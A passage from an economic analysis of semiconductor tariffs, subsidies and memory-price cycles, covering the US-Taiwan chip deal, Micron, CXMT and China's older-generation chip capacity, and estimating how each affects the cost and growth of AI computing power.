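The incentive stops once the foundry's US plants make 40 percent of the chips it sells in the country (1 ÷ 2.5), because its allowance then covers all the rest. In the example, that takes a fab with a capacity of 24,000 wafers a month. Lutnick has said the deal calls for Taiwan to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). The two percentages may match by coincidence, and moving 40 percent of all Taiwan's production would be a far larger shift. Cheng called that goal "impossible" in February. CFR's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* predicts that the two sides will keep disagreeing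 about how much production can and should move.

### What the allowance would count

The fact sheet measures the allowance in production capacity, but Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has described it as 2.5 times the amount a company invests, according to 三立新聞網. The choice of unit matters a lot for AI hardware because an accelerator is worth far more than the silicon in it. With about 27 good dies per wafer, two dies per accelerator and a price of $40,000 per accelerator, one $20,000 wafer supplies the dies for about $540,000 worth of accelerators.

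For the same foundry during construction, with a fab that costs $20 billion, the possible rules give very different results:

| What the allowance counts | Duty-free imports |
|---|---|
| The value of the wafers | $12 billion a year |
| The number of wafers, including those inside accelerators | Up to $324 billion worth of accelerators a year |
| 2.5 times the investment | $50 billion in total |

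The imports of processing units that Hsiao reported for the first half of 2026 come to about $286 billion a year. A single fab could exempt more than that if the allowance were measured in wafers, but would exempt about 4 percent of it if the allowance were measured by the wafers' value. Data centers could therefore bear most of a wider tariff or almost none of it, depending on which measure is used.

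### Chip designers that rely on foundries

Nvidia and AMD own no fabs, and Broadcom relies on foundries for its AI chips. All three would depend on TSMC's allowance to import those chips duty-free. Server makers or cloud companies often import the finished hardware, so the allowance would have to pass to them as well.

If the allowance were too small to cover every customer's chips, exempting one accelerator would be worth up to $6,000, the 15 percent duty on a $40,000 chip. TSMC could divide its allowance by order size, favor customers who order chips made in Phoenix, or charge for it. A startup with a small order would have little bargaining power. Under the polysilicon rules, before approving a plan, the secretary considers how the companies applying together will share the benefit. A similar rule for chips could address this problem by letting a designer apply jointly with its foundry.

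For the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, the terms could also depend on South Korea's treatment, because officials have considered separate rates and quotas for each country. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana that will package HBM but not make the memory chips inside it, so the plant would earn no allowance under a rule that counted only wafers.

### Promises and construction

Lutnick says the United States has secured $1.2 trillion of investment in chip production. That is much more than the $825 billion or so that companies have announced since the CHIPS Act passed in 2022. Most of either sum is still a plan, and the individual promises overlap:

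| Promise | Amount | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by Taiwanese companies under the deal | $250 billion | The fact sheet names no projects |
| Taiwan's credit guarantees | $250 billion | A first round raised $1.375 billion from 15 banks by June |
| TSMC in Arizona | $265 billion | One fab running, four more at earlier stages |
| Other Taiwanese companies, September 2026 | $20 billion | Planned, mainly for chip suppliers and AI server makers |
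| SK Hynix in Indiana | More than $4 billion | Broke ground in August |

The $500 billion figure often used in news reports combines the investment and the guarantees in the first two rows. The guarantees cost Taiwan money only if a borrower defaults. Kung said that the $20 billion in September was part of the $500 billion, not a new commitment.

TSMC's total also includes older plans. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, TSMC had promised $65 billion before March 2025, when it added $100 billion. It added another $100 billion in July 2026, and only this last increase came after the Taiwan deal. The department calls it a result of the deal, while Taiwan's cabinet described it as the company's own response to AI demand and to customers' wish for more regional supply chains, 謝 reported. Both governments have political reasons for their versions. Even if the deal caused the whole increase,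 it would account for only 38 percent of TSMC's total.

Lutnick's forecasts of US production are even less reliable than the investment figures. He said that the US share of world chip production was below 2 percent when Trump first took office, is heading toward 40 percent and could reach 50 percent by the end of Trump's second term, in January 2029. According to the Commerce Department's own fact sheet, the US share of wafer production was just under 10 percent in 2024, so he may have meant only the most advanced chips. Even for those, 50 percent by 2029 is unrealistic, because TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity, and not until after 2030.

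### Investment without public money

The best argument for this policy is that threatening a tariff can attract investment before anyone pays it. TSMC added $100 billion to its plans in July while US data centers were paying almost no chip duty, and the government offered no new grant. As long as the tariff remains a threat, AI companies face uncertainty but little added expense. But companies will take the threat less seriously if the government never carries it out.

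Public money has supported the investment. MeriTalk's *Commerce Taiwan Deal Pledges 500B to Expand US Chip Manufacturing* reports that TSMC won $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act grants in late 2024. The company can also claim the 35 percent tax credit on plants that qualify, and Taiwan's guarantees put its own taxpayers' money at risk. Nobody can tell how much TSMC would have promised in response to the tariff threat alone.

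Once a tariff begins, chip buyers may pay for the exemption. Suppose the foundry in the example imports 50,000 wafers a month duty-free and pays duty on another 10,000. If it can raise the price of all 60,000 by the full $3,000 duty per wafer, its customers pay an extra $180 million a month. The Treasury gets $30 million of that and the foundry keeps $150 million. The government would be subsidizing a fab without spending anything, but AI companies would have less money for chips.

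If chip prices don't rise, an exempt foundry is no better off than it would be without any tariff, because the exemption only spares it a tax. It then has a reason to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan, but no reason to build more capacity in total.

Even when the exemption increases a foundry's profits, it is a weaker reason to add capacity than a tax credit of the same size, because the foundry receives the credit even if demand is weak, while the exemption is worth little when US customers aren't buying. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab that earns $35 billion only if demand appears, a $7 billion credit lowered the probability of demand needed to break even from 57 to 37 percent. An exemption that added $7 billion to earnings only if demand appeared would lower it to 48 percent (20 ÷ 42).

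## Memory chips: how gluts and shortages change the price of computing

If governments persuade chipmakers to build more plants than demand requires, AI computing power could become cheaper. Memory is a good test because its makers have overbuilt every few years for decades. They last did so around the end of the pandemic, and in early 2023 Micron was selling memory for less than it cost to make. By mid-2026 memory was so expensive that Nvidia was reportedly reducing the amount in its newest AI servers, according to TrendForce (2026), a research firm that tracks chip prices.

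### Why memory makers build too much and then too little

Memory makers have to decide on new plants years before they can sell anything from them, because cleanrooms are slow to build, the manufacturing is very complex and labor is short (Fortune, 2026). When prices are high, every maker has the money and a reason to expand, so new plants tend to open at around the same time.

Once a plant is running, its owner has little reason to cut output. Suppose a DRAM chip costs $3 to make, of which $2 is its share of the building and machines and $1 is materials, electricity and wages. At a price of $2, the maker loses $1 on every chip it sells, but it would lose $2 on every chip it didn't make, because it has already paid for the building and machines. It therefore keeps producing until the price falls close to $1, so even a small surplus can push prices far below full cost.

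Makers can't earn back the cost of a new plant at such prices, so they postpone construction and order fewer machines. Demand keeps growing in the meantime. A few years later the spare capacity is gone, and buyers bid up the price of the chips that existing plants can make.

### From the 2023 glut to the shortage of 2026

Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 fiscal year to $15.5 billion in 2023. In the worst quarter its gross margin was about minus 33 percent, partly because it wrote down the value of unsold chips. It cut production and reduced capital spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion. SK Hynix and Samsung also lost money on memory and cut output.

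Those cuts came just as AI companies were starting to order large quantities of HBM. Micron's capital spending was back to $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to its *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025), but plants started then could not add to supply in 2026.

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026, 40 percent in the third and an estimated 20 percent in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these increases would triple the price in nine months (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 3.02). Makers sold more than $192 billion worth of DRAM in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's gross margin reached 87 percent in the quarter to September 3, which means that $100 worth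 of memory cost the company $13 to make, compared with $133 in the worst quarter of 2023.

Prices are now rising more slowly, but the shortage isn't over. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) gives two other reasons for the slowdown: long-term contracts cap the price of almost half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly afford to pay more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further price rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

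Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This forecast probably describes only the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts, because the makers' total output is growing.

Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and its chief executive told investors that he could not see when supply and demand would balance. Micron has an interest in predicting shortages, but its customers have also committed money on that expectation. According to Wallstreetcn, they have signed 26 contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they take the chips, and have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits. Some of the contracts run to 2031. TSMC builds cautiously because it would have to pay for an empty fab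 itself, and contracts like these move part of that risk to customers.

### How HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM

Memory output is growing much more slowly than AI chip output. Dolphin Research expects total DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low to mid 20s in 2026, while the computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. AI companies have been getting most of their extra memory by taking capacity from other buyers.

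HBM makes this worse because it uses more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). If makers switch 20 percent of their wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, they lose 20 percent of their ordinary DRAM and gain only a third of that amount in HBM, so their total output in bits falls by about 13 percent.

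Buyers of phones and PCs have lost the most. Micron's unit for those products was the only one of its units to ship less memory in a recent quarter, even though it earned an 88 percent margin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that memory makers are still moving capacity from phones to servers, and that the PC supply may shrink in 2027.

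AI companies also need ordinary DRAM, for the processors that work alongside accelerators and for the general-purpose servers that run AI agents. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte for server memory in early 2026. At that price, HBM has to sell for more than $24 per gigabyte to bring in as much revenue per wafer as server memory. If the price of server memory has since tripled along with contract prices in general, HBM has to sell for more than $72. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4, the newest type of HBM, will sell for only $24 to $44 per gigabyte in 2027, and the investment bank Bernstein forecasts $53.

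HBM may therefore have become less profitable than ordinary DRAM. Micron told investors that sharply higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap in margins between the two, which implies that HBM currently earns less. Accelerator designers will probably have to pay more for HBM if they want memory makers to keep converting wafers to it.

### Memory's share of the cost of an AI server

Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* estimates that in Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, memory makes up $24,297 of the $38,902 component cost of a module combining a processor with accelerators. That is 62 percent, about the same share as for AI chips in late 2025.

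Memory is a smaller share of the price customers pay than of Nvidia's component costs, because Nvidia charges about four times what the components cost. PC Gamer reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a cloud company pays $7.8 million for a Rubin rack with 72 accelerators, including $2.0 million (26 percent) for memory. Tom's Hardware's breakdown suggests that the $2.0 million covers only ordinary DRAM and flash storage, and that the HBM is counted in the price of the accelerators. Two generations earlier, memory made up 5 to 10 percent of a rack's cost, according to Longport.

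Bernstein's estimate is higher. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the bank expects Nvidia to pass the higher cost of HBM on to its customers. Digital Citizen's *Nvidia Vera Rubin Rack Pricing Could Climb as HBM4 Memory Costs Surge* reports that memory and storage would then account for about $3.2 million, or 35 percent, of a rack's price. These are outside estimates of a product that is only beginning to ship, so the true share could be below 26 percent or above 35 percent.

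TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, with DRAM and flash taking 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 50 percent in 2027. If all three numbers were right, the companies would spend 9 percent less on everything other than memory in 2027 than in 2026 (1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 = 0.91). That is hard to believe when they are still building data centers as fast as they can get power and chips.

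### What happens if memory prices halve or double

The effect of memory prices on the cost of a data center is

change in cost = change in memory price × memory's share of a rack × racks' share of the data center

CCIA's figure for the share of data-center spending that goes to servers, storage and network equipment, 78 percent, can serve as the last term. The two estimates of a rack's price then give these results:

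| | Memory is 26% of a rack | Memory is 35% of a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory price halves: cost of a data center | −10% | −14% |
| Computing power that a fixed budget buys | +11% | +16% |
| Memory price doubles: cost of a data center | +20% | +27% |
| Computing power that a fixed budget buys | −17% | −22% |

In a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, halving the price of memory would let AI companies reach each level of computing power 42 to 59 days sooner. Doubling it would delay them by 73 to 97 days, which is longer than the 58-day delay from a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers.

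Prices could also fall by much more than half. If Micron's 87 percent margin is typical of the industry and makers went back to 40 percent, memory would cost 78 percent less (0.13 ÷ 0.60 = 0.22). Data centers would cost 16 to 21 percent less, and AI companies would gain about two to three months. This gain would happen only once, because prices can't keep falling that fast after the extra margin is gone.

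The table assumes that Nvidia passes on all savings. It probably would for ordinary DRAM and flash, which other companies also sell to server makers. But HBM comes inside the accelerator. According to streetsignal, an investor newsletter, HBM is the most expensive component of Nvidia's B200 but a small part of its price. Nvidia sets that price mainly by what buyers will pay, so it could keep most of the savings on HBM while accelerators are scarce.

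All these figures are also based on the assumption that money is the limiting factor, which it is not in late 2026. Microsoft's capital spending plan of $190 billion for its 2026 fiscal year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI. Microsoft was therefore paying 15 percent more for the same equipment (25 ÷ 165), almost exactly the increase CCIA says the tariff would cause. Meta raised its budget by $10 billion for the same reason. CCIA expects a price increase of that size to make large cloud companies cut their planned investment by 10 percent, but Microsoft and Meta responded by spending more.

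A shortage can also change what companies build. TrendForce notes that without a design change, memory would have made up about 29 percent of the cost of a Rubin rack's parts, while Nvidia reportedly wants 20 percent. Nvidia may therefore use smaller memory modules next to the ordinary processors. The same supply of DRAM would then equip more racks, although each rack might handle some AI work less well.

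### Whether subsidies for Micron ease the shortage

A subsidized memory plant would add to AI computing power directly by making HBM, or indirectly by making ordinary DRAM and so freeing other plants to make HBM. Micron has CHIPS Act awards of about $6.4 billion for plants in Idaho, New York and Virginia. None of the new plants is making chips yet, but Micron's existing Virginia plant has started on an improved type of memory.

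| Site | Expected first output |
|---|---|
| Manassas, Virginia (expansion) | Began in 2026: DDR4, an older type of DRAM, for cars, industry and defense |
| First Idaho fab | Mid-2027 |
| Second Idaho fab | Late 2028 |
| First New York fab | 2030 |

Micron first planned to open the New York fab, in Clay, near Syracuse, in 2028. In November 2025 it moved the opening to the third quarter of 2030. The Congressional Research Service found several explanations for the delay. The county government blamed shortages of labor and supplies. Micron said it had revised the schedule after looking at how long construction took elsewhere, including at TSMC's site in Arizona. The project also needed a federal environmental review because Micron wanted to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands.

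Micron then poured the first concrete in July, more than three months ahead of its new plan (Micron, 2026). But as of December 1, the first wafers were still due in 2030, according to *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026).

In June 2025, before it announced the New York delay, Micron decided to open a second Idaho fab first, so the later New York opening doesn't mean it will lose two years of a whole fab's output. The second Idaho fab can share engineers and researchers with the one next door, according to Tom's Hardware. Micron will still have new US capacity in 2028, but one fab fewer in 2029 than if it had built both on time.

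Subsidies probably did not increase Micron's worldwide output. When the company expanded its US plans in 2025, it said it would keep managing its supply growth "consistent with market conditions", according to I-Connect007's *Micron, Trump Administration Announce Expanded U.S. Investments in Leading-Edge DRAM Manufacturing*. It made a similar promise in July 2026, when it raised its planned US investment to $250 billion through 2035. Like TSMC, Micron seems to decide how much to build before it decides where, so US subsidies probably moved more capacity than they added. Its long-term goal of making 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States also concerns where it builds.

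Micron is also expanding in Asia, where some of the new capacity will arrive sooner. It started building a new cleanroom in Hiroshima, Japan, in mid-2026 and will start moving in equipment in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). In Taiwan, Micron should be shipping in volume from an existing building by mid-2027. New York is slower partly because Micron is building on an empty site.

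The company also no longer needs the CHIPS Act awards, which equal about two weeks of its cash flow. It took in $44 billion from operations in one quarter of 2026. It plans to spend about $25 billion on plants and equipment in the first half of fiscal 2027, which it says its long-term contracts make possible. From December 9, two years after it signed its main CHIPS Act agreement, it intends to return more cash to shareholders, mostly by buying back shares.

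Micron's main award, like most of the others, came too late for the 2023 slump, when it would have mattered far more. Subsidies tend to arrive late because legislators agree to pay for plants in response to shortages. The money then adds to a boom, and the plants may open during the next glut. A government that wanted to prevent shortages would offer its largest subsidies when memory was cheap and few voters were thinking about it.

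The 35 percent tax credit has the same weakness, since makers invest most when prices are high. Micron (2026) plans to spend about $20 billion in New York alone by the end of the decade. If all of that qualifies, the credit will be worth about $7 billion, more than the company's awards for all its US sites.

### CXMT and the price of memory outside China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is a better candidate for a company that subsidies have made larger than it would otherwise be. The city of Hefei and state investment funds have financed it since its founding in 2016, and it kept expanding through the 2023 glut while its rivals cut back. Its wafer output has grown 18-fold in a few years, according to an estimate in TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM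 market in Q2* (2026) reports that it had 10 percent of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

CXMT can lower prices abroad without exporting much. If a Chinese phone maker buys from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has more memory to sell to everyone else. A simple estimate of the effect is

price without CXMT ÷ actual price = (1 − CXMT's share of supply)^(−1/*e*)

where *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. With a share of 10 percent, DRAM would cost 10 percent more without CXMT if *e* is 1.15, the value that ITIF used for chips in general. If *e* is 0.5, which may be closer to the truth for buyers who can't do without memory, it would cost 23 percent more. Both results are upper limits, because other makers would probably have built more if CXMT had not existed.

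CXMT raises its prices when its competitors do, though. Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the company has come out of the shortage with much higher profits and more power over prices. Even if its output lowers world prices by a tenth, buyers will hardly notice after a year in which prices tripled.

In late 2024, when memory was plentiful, Korean media reported that CXMT, a subsidized maker, was selling DDR4 for about half of what its Korean rivals charged. The low prices helped buyers for a few months but then contributed to a shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron announced that they would phase out most of their DDR4 production, and by mid-2025 DDR4 prices had risen steeply.

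CXMT could do more for AI if it made HBM in large quantities. It is using its profits to develop HBM and raised $4.4 billion from its stock market listing, according to Lin (2026), in *CXMT reaches 7.67% DRAM share with US$4.4B IPO, 2028 tech roadmap*. It wants 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030 but has limited access to advanced chipmaking tools, according to Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. Its HBM would probably go to Chinese accelerators first, easing a shortage that US export controls have made worse.

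Investors disagree widely about how far CXMT will disrupt the market. *CXMT listing fuels concerns over DRAM prices and global memory competition* (Yang, 2026) reports that estimates of the company's future value ranged from $160 billion to $1.1 trillion when it listed. If CXMT did reach 30 percent while AI demand was still strong, memory would get cheaper and accelerator makers could use the capacity that Samsung and SK Hynix no longer needed for phones and PCs. If demand had weakened by then, CXMT might keep its plants running with state support, and the other makers would cut investment even more than they did in 2023.

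### Could companies build too many accelerators?

Accelerators in data centers, like memory plants, cost a lot up front and relatively little to run. Suppose an accelerator costs $60,000, including its share of the server and the building, and runs for five years. That comes to $1.37 an hour, and electricity and staff add perhaps another 30 cents. The owner needs $1.67 an hour to recover the full cost, but in a glut would still rent out the chip at 40 cents, since that covers the running costs and an idle chip earns nothing. Users could then pay about 75 percent less, a far bigger saving than any fall in memory prices would bring.

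Rents have already fallen once, from between $4 and $8 an hour for an H100 at many cloud companies in 2023 to around $2 at some by late 2024. The largest companies kept buying despite these signs of a glut, and CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. These figures are not fully comparable because rents differ a lot between long contracts and hourly use.

China had something closer to a real glut. Companies there, encouraged by local governments, built hundreds of AI data centers in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review relayed reports from Chinese media that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Many of the sites were in remote places with cheap power, or their owners had designed them for training when customers wanted to run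 finished models. By October 2026 China had a severe shortage, and buyers there were paying three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier.

Idle chips are therefore weak evidence that the world has too many of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. A year later, hundreds of thousands of H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for the Chinese government's approval. In a glut, chips would have power and permission to run, but no customers would pay enough to cover their cost. There is no sign of that as of late 2026.

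### What the fiber glut did to investment

The usual warning for AI companies is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Telecom companies raised more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, to build networks for internet traffic that many of them believed was doubling every few months. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. By a common estimate, less than 5 percent of US fiber was in use after the boom ended in 2001, and the price of sending data collapsed.

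Internet companies benefited from the cheap fiber-optic capacity for years, but WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had helped build it, went bankrupt in 2002. Suppliers suffered too. Sales at Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2003 because hardly anyone needed to lay new fiber on the main routes.

A glut of accelerators would also make computing cheaper and slow its growth. Suppose companies own 100 units of computing power and had planned to add 150 next year. When rental prices collapse, customers put idle chips to work and get perhaps 20 percent more computing out of the existing 100 units. But owners can't recover the cost of new chips, so they add only 30 units, and the total reaches 130 instead of 250. Part of the missing 120 would have stood idle anyway, because weak demand caused the glut. If demand recovers a year later,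 however, the fabs and memory plants needed to meet it won't have been built.

Users would also benefit for less time than they did with fiber. A cable lasts for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. But chip performance per dollar is rising 49 percent a year, so a new chip that matches a $40,000 accelerator costs about $12,000 after three years (40,000 ÷ 1.49³). Buildings and power connections keep their value much longer and would be more useful than the chips after an AI bust.

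The effect of a memory surplus on the growth of AI computing power depends more on its cause than on its size. If subsidized plants produced too much memory while AI companies still wanted every accelerator they could get, cheaper memory would let them add more computing power until logic wafers, packaging or electricity ran short. If the surplus came from a fall in AI demand, memory would be cheap because few companies were building data centers.

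## China's subsidized older-generation chips: whether the surplus reaches AI hardware

Since 2015 China has added more capacity for older-generation chips than the rest of the world combined. In 2023 foundries could not sell all of it, and prices fell. By late 2026 China's two largest foundries were running at full capacity, partly because AI data centers use older-generation chips too. Lower prices for these chips would save AI companies very little, but a shortage could delay servers worth far more than the chips.

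### How much capacity China has added

Chips made with processes of 28 nanometers or larger usually count as older-generation. They made up 88 percent of all chips sold in 2023 but only 40 percent of their value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). SIA (2025), the US chipmakers' trade association, gave these approximate figures for the plants that make them:

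| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2 million wafers a month | 3.0 million |
| World | 6.0 million wafers a month | 8.5 million |

China therefore accounted for 72 percent of the growth (1.8 ÷ 2.5). The world's capacity grew about 4.4 percent a year while world demand grew 2.9 percent, so over the eight years capacity rose about 13 percent relative to demand. SIA also compares that growth in demand with the growth in China's capacity, 12.1 percent a year, which makes the surplus look larger than it was because China started from a small base.

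When demand fell after the pandemic, foundries began a price war. By the end of 2023 GlobalFoundries and Samsung had cut some prices by 10 to 30 percent or left certain markets, according to Caixin Global's *Sanctions Spark Race to Bottom for China's Lower-End Chipmakers* (2024). TrendForce's *UMC, VIS, PSMC Cut Prices for Mature Process Wafers to Boost Production* (2023) reported that the Taiwanese foundry PSMC was using about 60 percent of its capacity. China's largest foundry, SMIC, earned 69 percent less in early 2024 than a year earlier, and its rival Hua Hong earned 79 percent less.

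The surplus has since disappeared. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026). 凤凰网 calculated in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) that SMIC's average revenue per wafer had risen about 11 percent in a year, although part of the increase came from a different mix of products. The business news outlet 第一财经 reported that Hua Hong ran at 102.9 percent of its rated capacity and has raised its prices by 10 to 15 percent this year. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects the shortage to last until at least the middle of 2028.

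Cuts by TSMC and Samsung, which are closing or converting lines that use older 8-inch wafers, also contributed. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) forecast that the world's 8-inch capacity would shrink by 2.4 percent this year.

### The evidence that subsidies paid for it

SIA found that Chinese foundries spent $112 on plants and equipment for every $100 of revenue, compared with $33 for foundries elsewhere. No company can keep that up from its own earnings, so governments, lenders or shareholders must have supplied the rest. The Congressional Research Service counts more than $150 billion in announced state funding for China's chip industry. OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that chip companies based in China get larger subsidies relative to revenue than those based elsewhere.

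The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that, among surveyed chip suppliers that could compare prices, 72 percent of their wafers were cheaper at Chinese foundries. The median price was 10 percent lower. Subsidies could explain that gap, but so could lower costs or the foundries' willingness to accept lower profits.

China's commerce ministry says the OECD overlooks Chinese companies' scale, efficiency and technical progress, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*. In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo studied more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and found that emerging industries received only a minority of subsidies. But a minority of a very large total can still be a lot of money for one industry. Goldberg and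 colleagues estimate that support is no higher in China than in Japan or South Korea, but they leave out grants for building plants.

US export controls probably also directed investment toward older-generation chips. A Chinese company that can't buy machines for leading-edge chips can still spend its subsidies on a 28-nanometer plant.

Some of the capacity behind the 1.8 million wafers a month would otherwise have been built outside China. Several US chip suppliers told the Commerce Department that they could not find foundries outside China willing to take their orders, partly because those foundries saw too little profit in the work. Without the Chinese plants, prices would have been higher, and some of those foundries might have expanded.

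### US duties on Chinese chips

The United States charges a 50 percent tariff on semiconductors from China under a 2018 Section 301 case about technology transfer. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) ruled on a second case, about China's efforts to dominate the chip industry. The resulting tariff covers 18 tariff subheadings and is added to the 50 percent, but its rate is zero until June 23, 2027, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days before that date. It has also put a 12.5 percent tariff on China over forced labor.

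The chip tariffs apply only to chips imported on their own. An importer pays $5 in duty on a $10 Chinese power chip under the 50 percent tariff, but none if the same chip is inside a power supply from Thailand. Most AI servers arrive assembled, so the current duties hardly affect them. The Congressional Research Service lists a tariff on Chinese chips inside other products as an option for Congress.

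A procurement law may matter more to cloud companies. From December 2027, it will bar US government agencies from buying products and services that include chips from certain Chinese companies. In the Commerce Department's survey, 44 percent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

### Why a 28-nanometer plant can't make modern accelerators

Nvidia's largest 28-nanometer graphics chip, from 2015, has 8 billion transistors on about 600 square millimeters, while the H100 has 80 billion on 814. Fitting the H100's transistors onto 28-nanometer silicon would take about 6,000 square millimeters, 7.4 times the H100's area. Chipmaking machines can't print a single chip that large, so a designer would have to divide the work among about eight chips. Together they would use several times as much electricity as one H100, a serious drawback when data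 centers are short of power.

The silicon would not be much cheaper. SMIC's average revenue is about $1,008 per 8-inch wafer, which equals about $2,270 for a 12-inch wafer with 2.25 times the area. At that price, 7.4 times as much silicon would cost $16,800, compared with the $20,000 assumed earlier for a leading-edge wafer. The added cost of packaging eight chips instead of one would eliminate the difference.

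Upgrading an older-generation plant is difficult because the Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips with older machines by exposing each wafer several times, but the extra steps take time and lower the yield of large chips. A plant owner would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are scarce even for Nvidia.

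Experience making older-generation chips helps with making advanced ones. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say that up to 80 percent of the technology carries over from one process generation to the next. But about five generations separate 28 and 5 nanometers, so at that rate at most a third would carry over from 28 to 5 (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Profits from older-generation chips could also help SMIC pay for more advanced lines. Both effects would take years, and any resulting accelerators would probably go to Chinese companies first.

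### Older-generation chips in an AI data center

AI hardware still contains many older-generation chips. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) and TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) name the main ones:

| Part | What it does | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Power chips | Control the voltage and flow of electricity to processors | 55 nanometers and larger, often on 8-inch wafers |
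| Silicon interposers | Connect logic and memory in advanced packaging | 55–65 nanometers |
| FPGAs | Handle control and network tasks that engineers can reprogram | 28–40 nanometers |
| Photonic chips | Carry data between machines as light | Older processes |
| Management controllers | Let operators monitor and restart a server remotely | Older processes |

The size of the market limits how much cheaper chips can save. Suppose foundries sell about $56 billion of older-generation chips a year. For comparison, TrendForce expected the nine largest cloud companies to invest $830 billion in 2026. The table uses the 10 percent discount from the Commerce Department's survey and the 30 percent that one industry executive gave as the largest gap, according to CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*. The shares of output that go to AI are also assumptions.

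| Share of output used for AI | Price cut | Saving | Share of $830 billion | Time gained at current growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | $1.4 billion | 0.2% | Less than a day |
| 25% | 30% | $4.2 billion | 0.5% | 2 days |
| 100% | 30% | $16.8 billion | 2.0% | 8 days |

The last row is impossible because cars, phones and appliances also need these chips. The market figure leaves out companies such as Texas Instruments that make chips in their own fabs, but even if we doubled the second row to allow for them, the saving would be only 1 percent.

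For AI hardware, the supply of older-generation chips matters more than their price, because a $7.8 million rack can't run without power chips that cost a few dollars each. TrendForce found that Taiwanese foundries are switching lines from display and camera chips to power chips for AI, and that many of the customers they turn away are moving to Chinese foundries. By taking those customers, Chinese foundries help free Taiwanese capacity for AI power chips, even when none of their own chips go into AI servers.

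China's subsidies may also help TSMC, which is cutting older-generation capacity in favor of leading-edge chips and advanced packaging. TSMC is doing this slowly because its accelerator customers also need older-generation chips. If other customers can buy these chips from China, TSMC can convert its lines sooner. Nobody has measured how many extra accelerators this allows, but it is the most plausible way for Chinese subsidies to increase the world's AI computing power at present.

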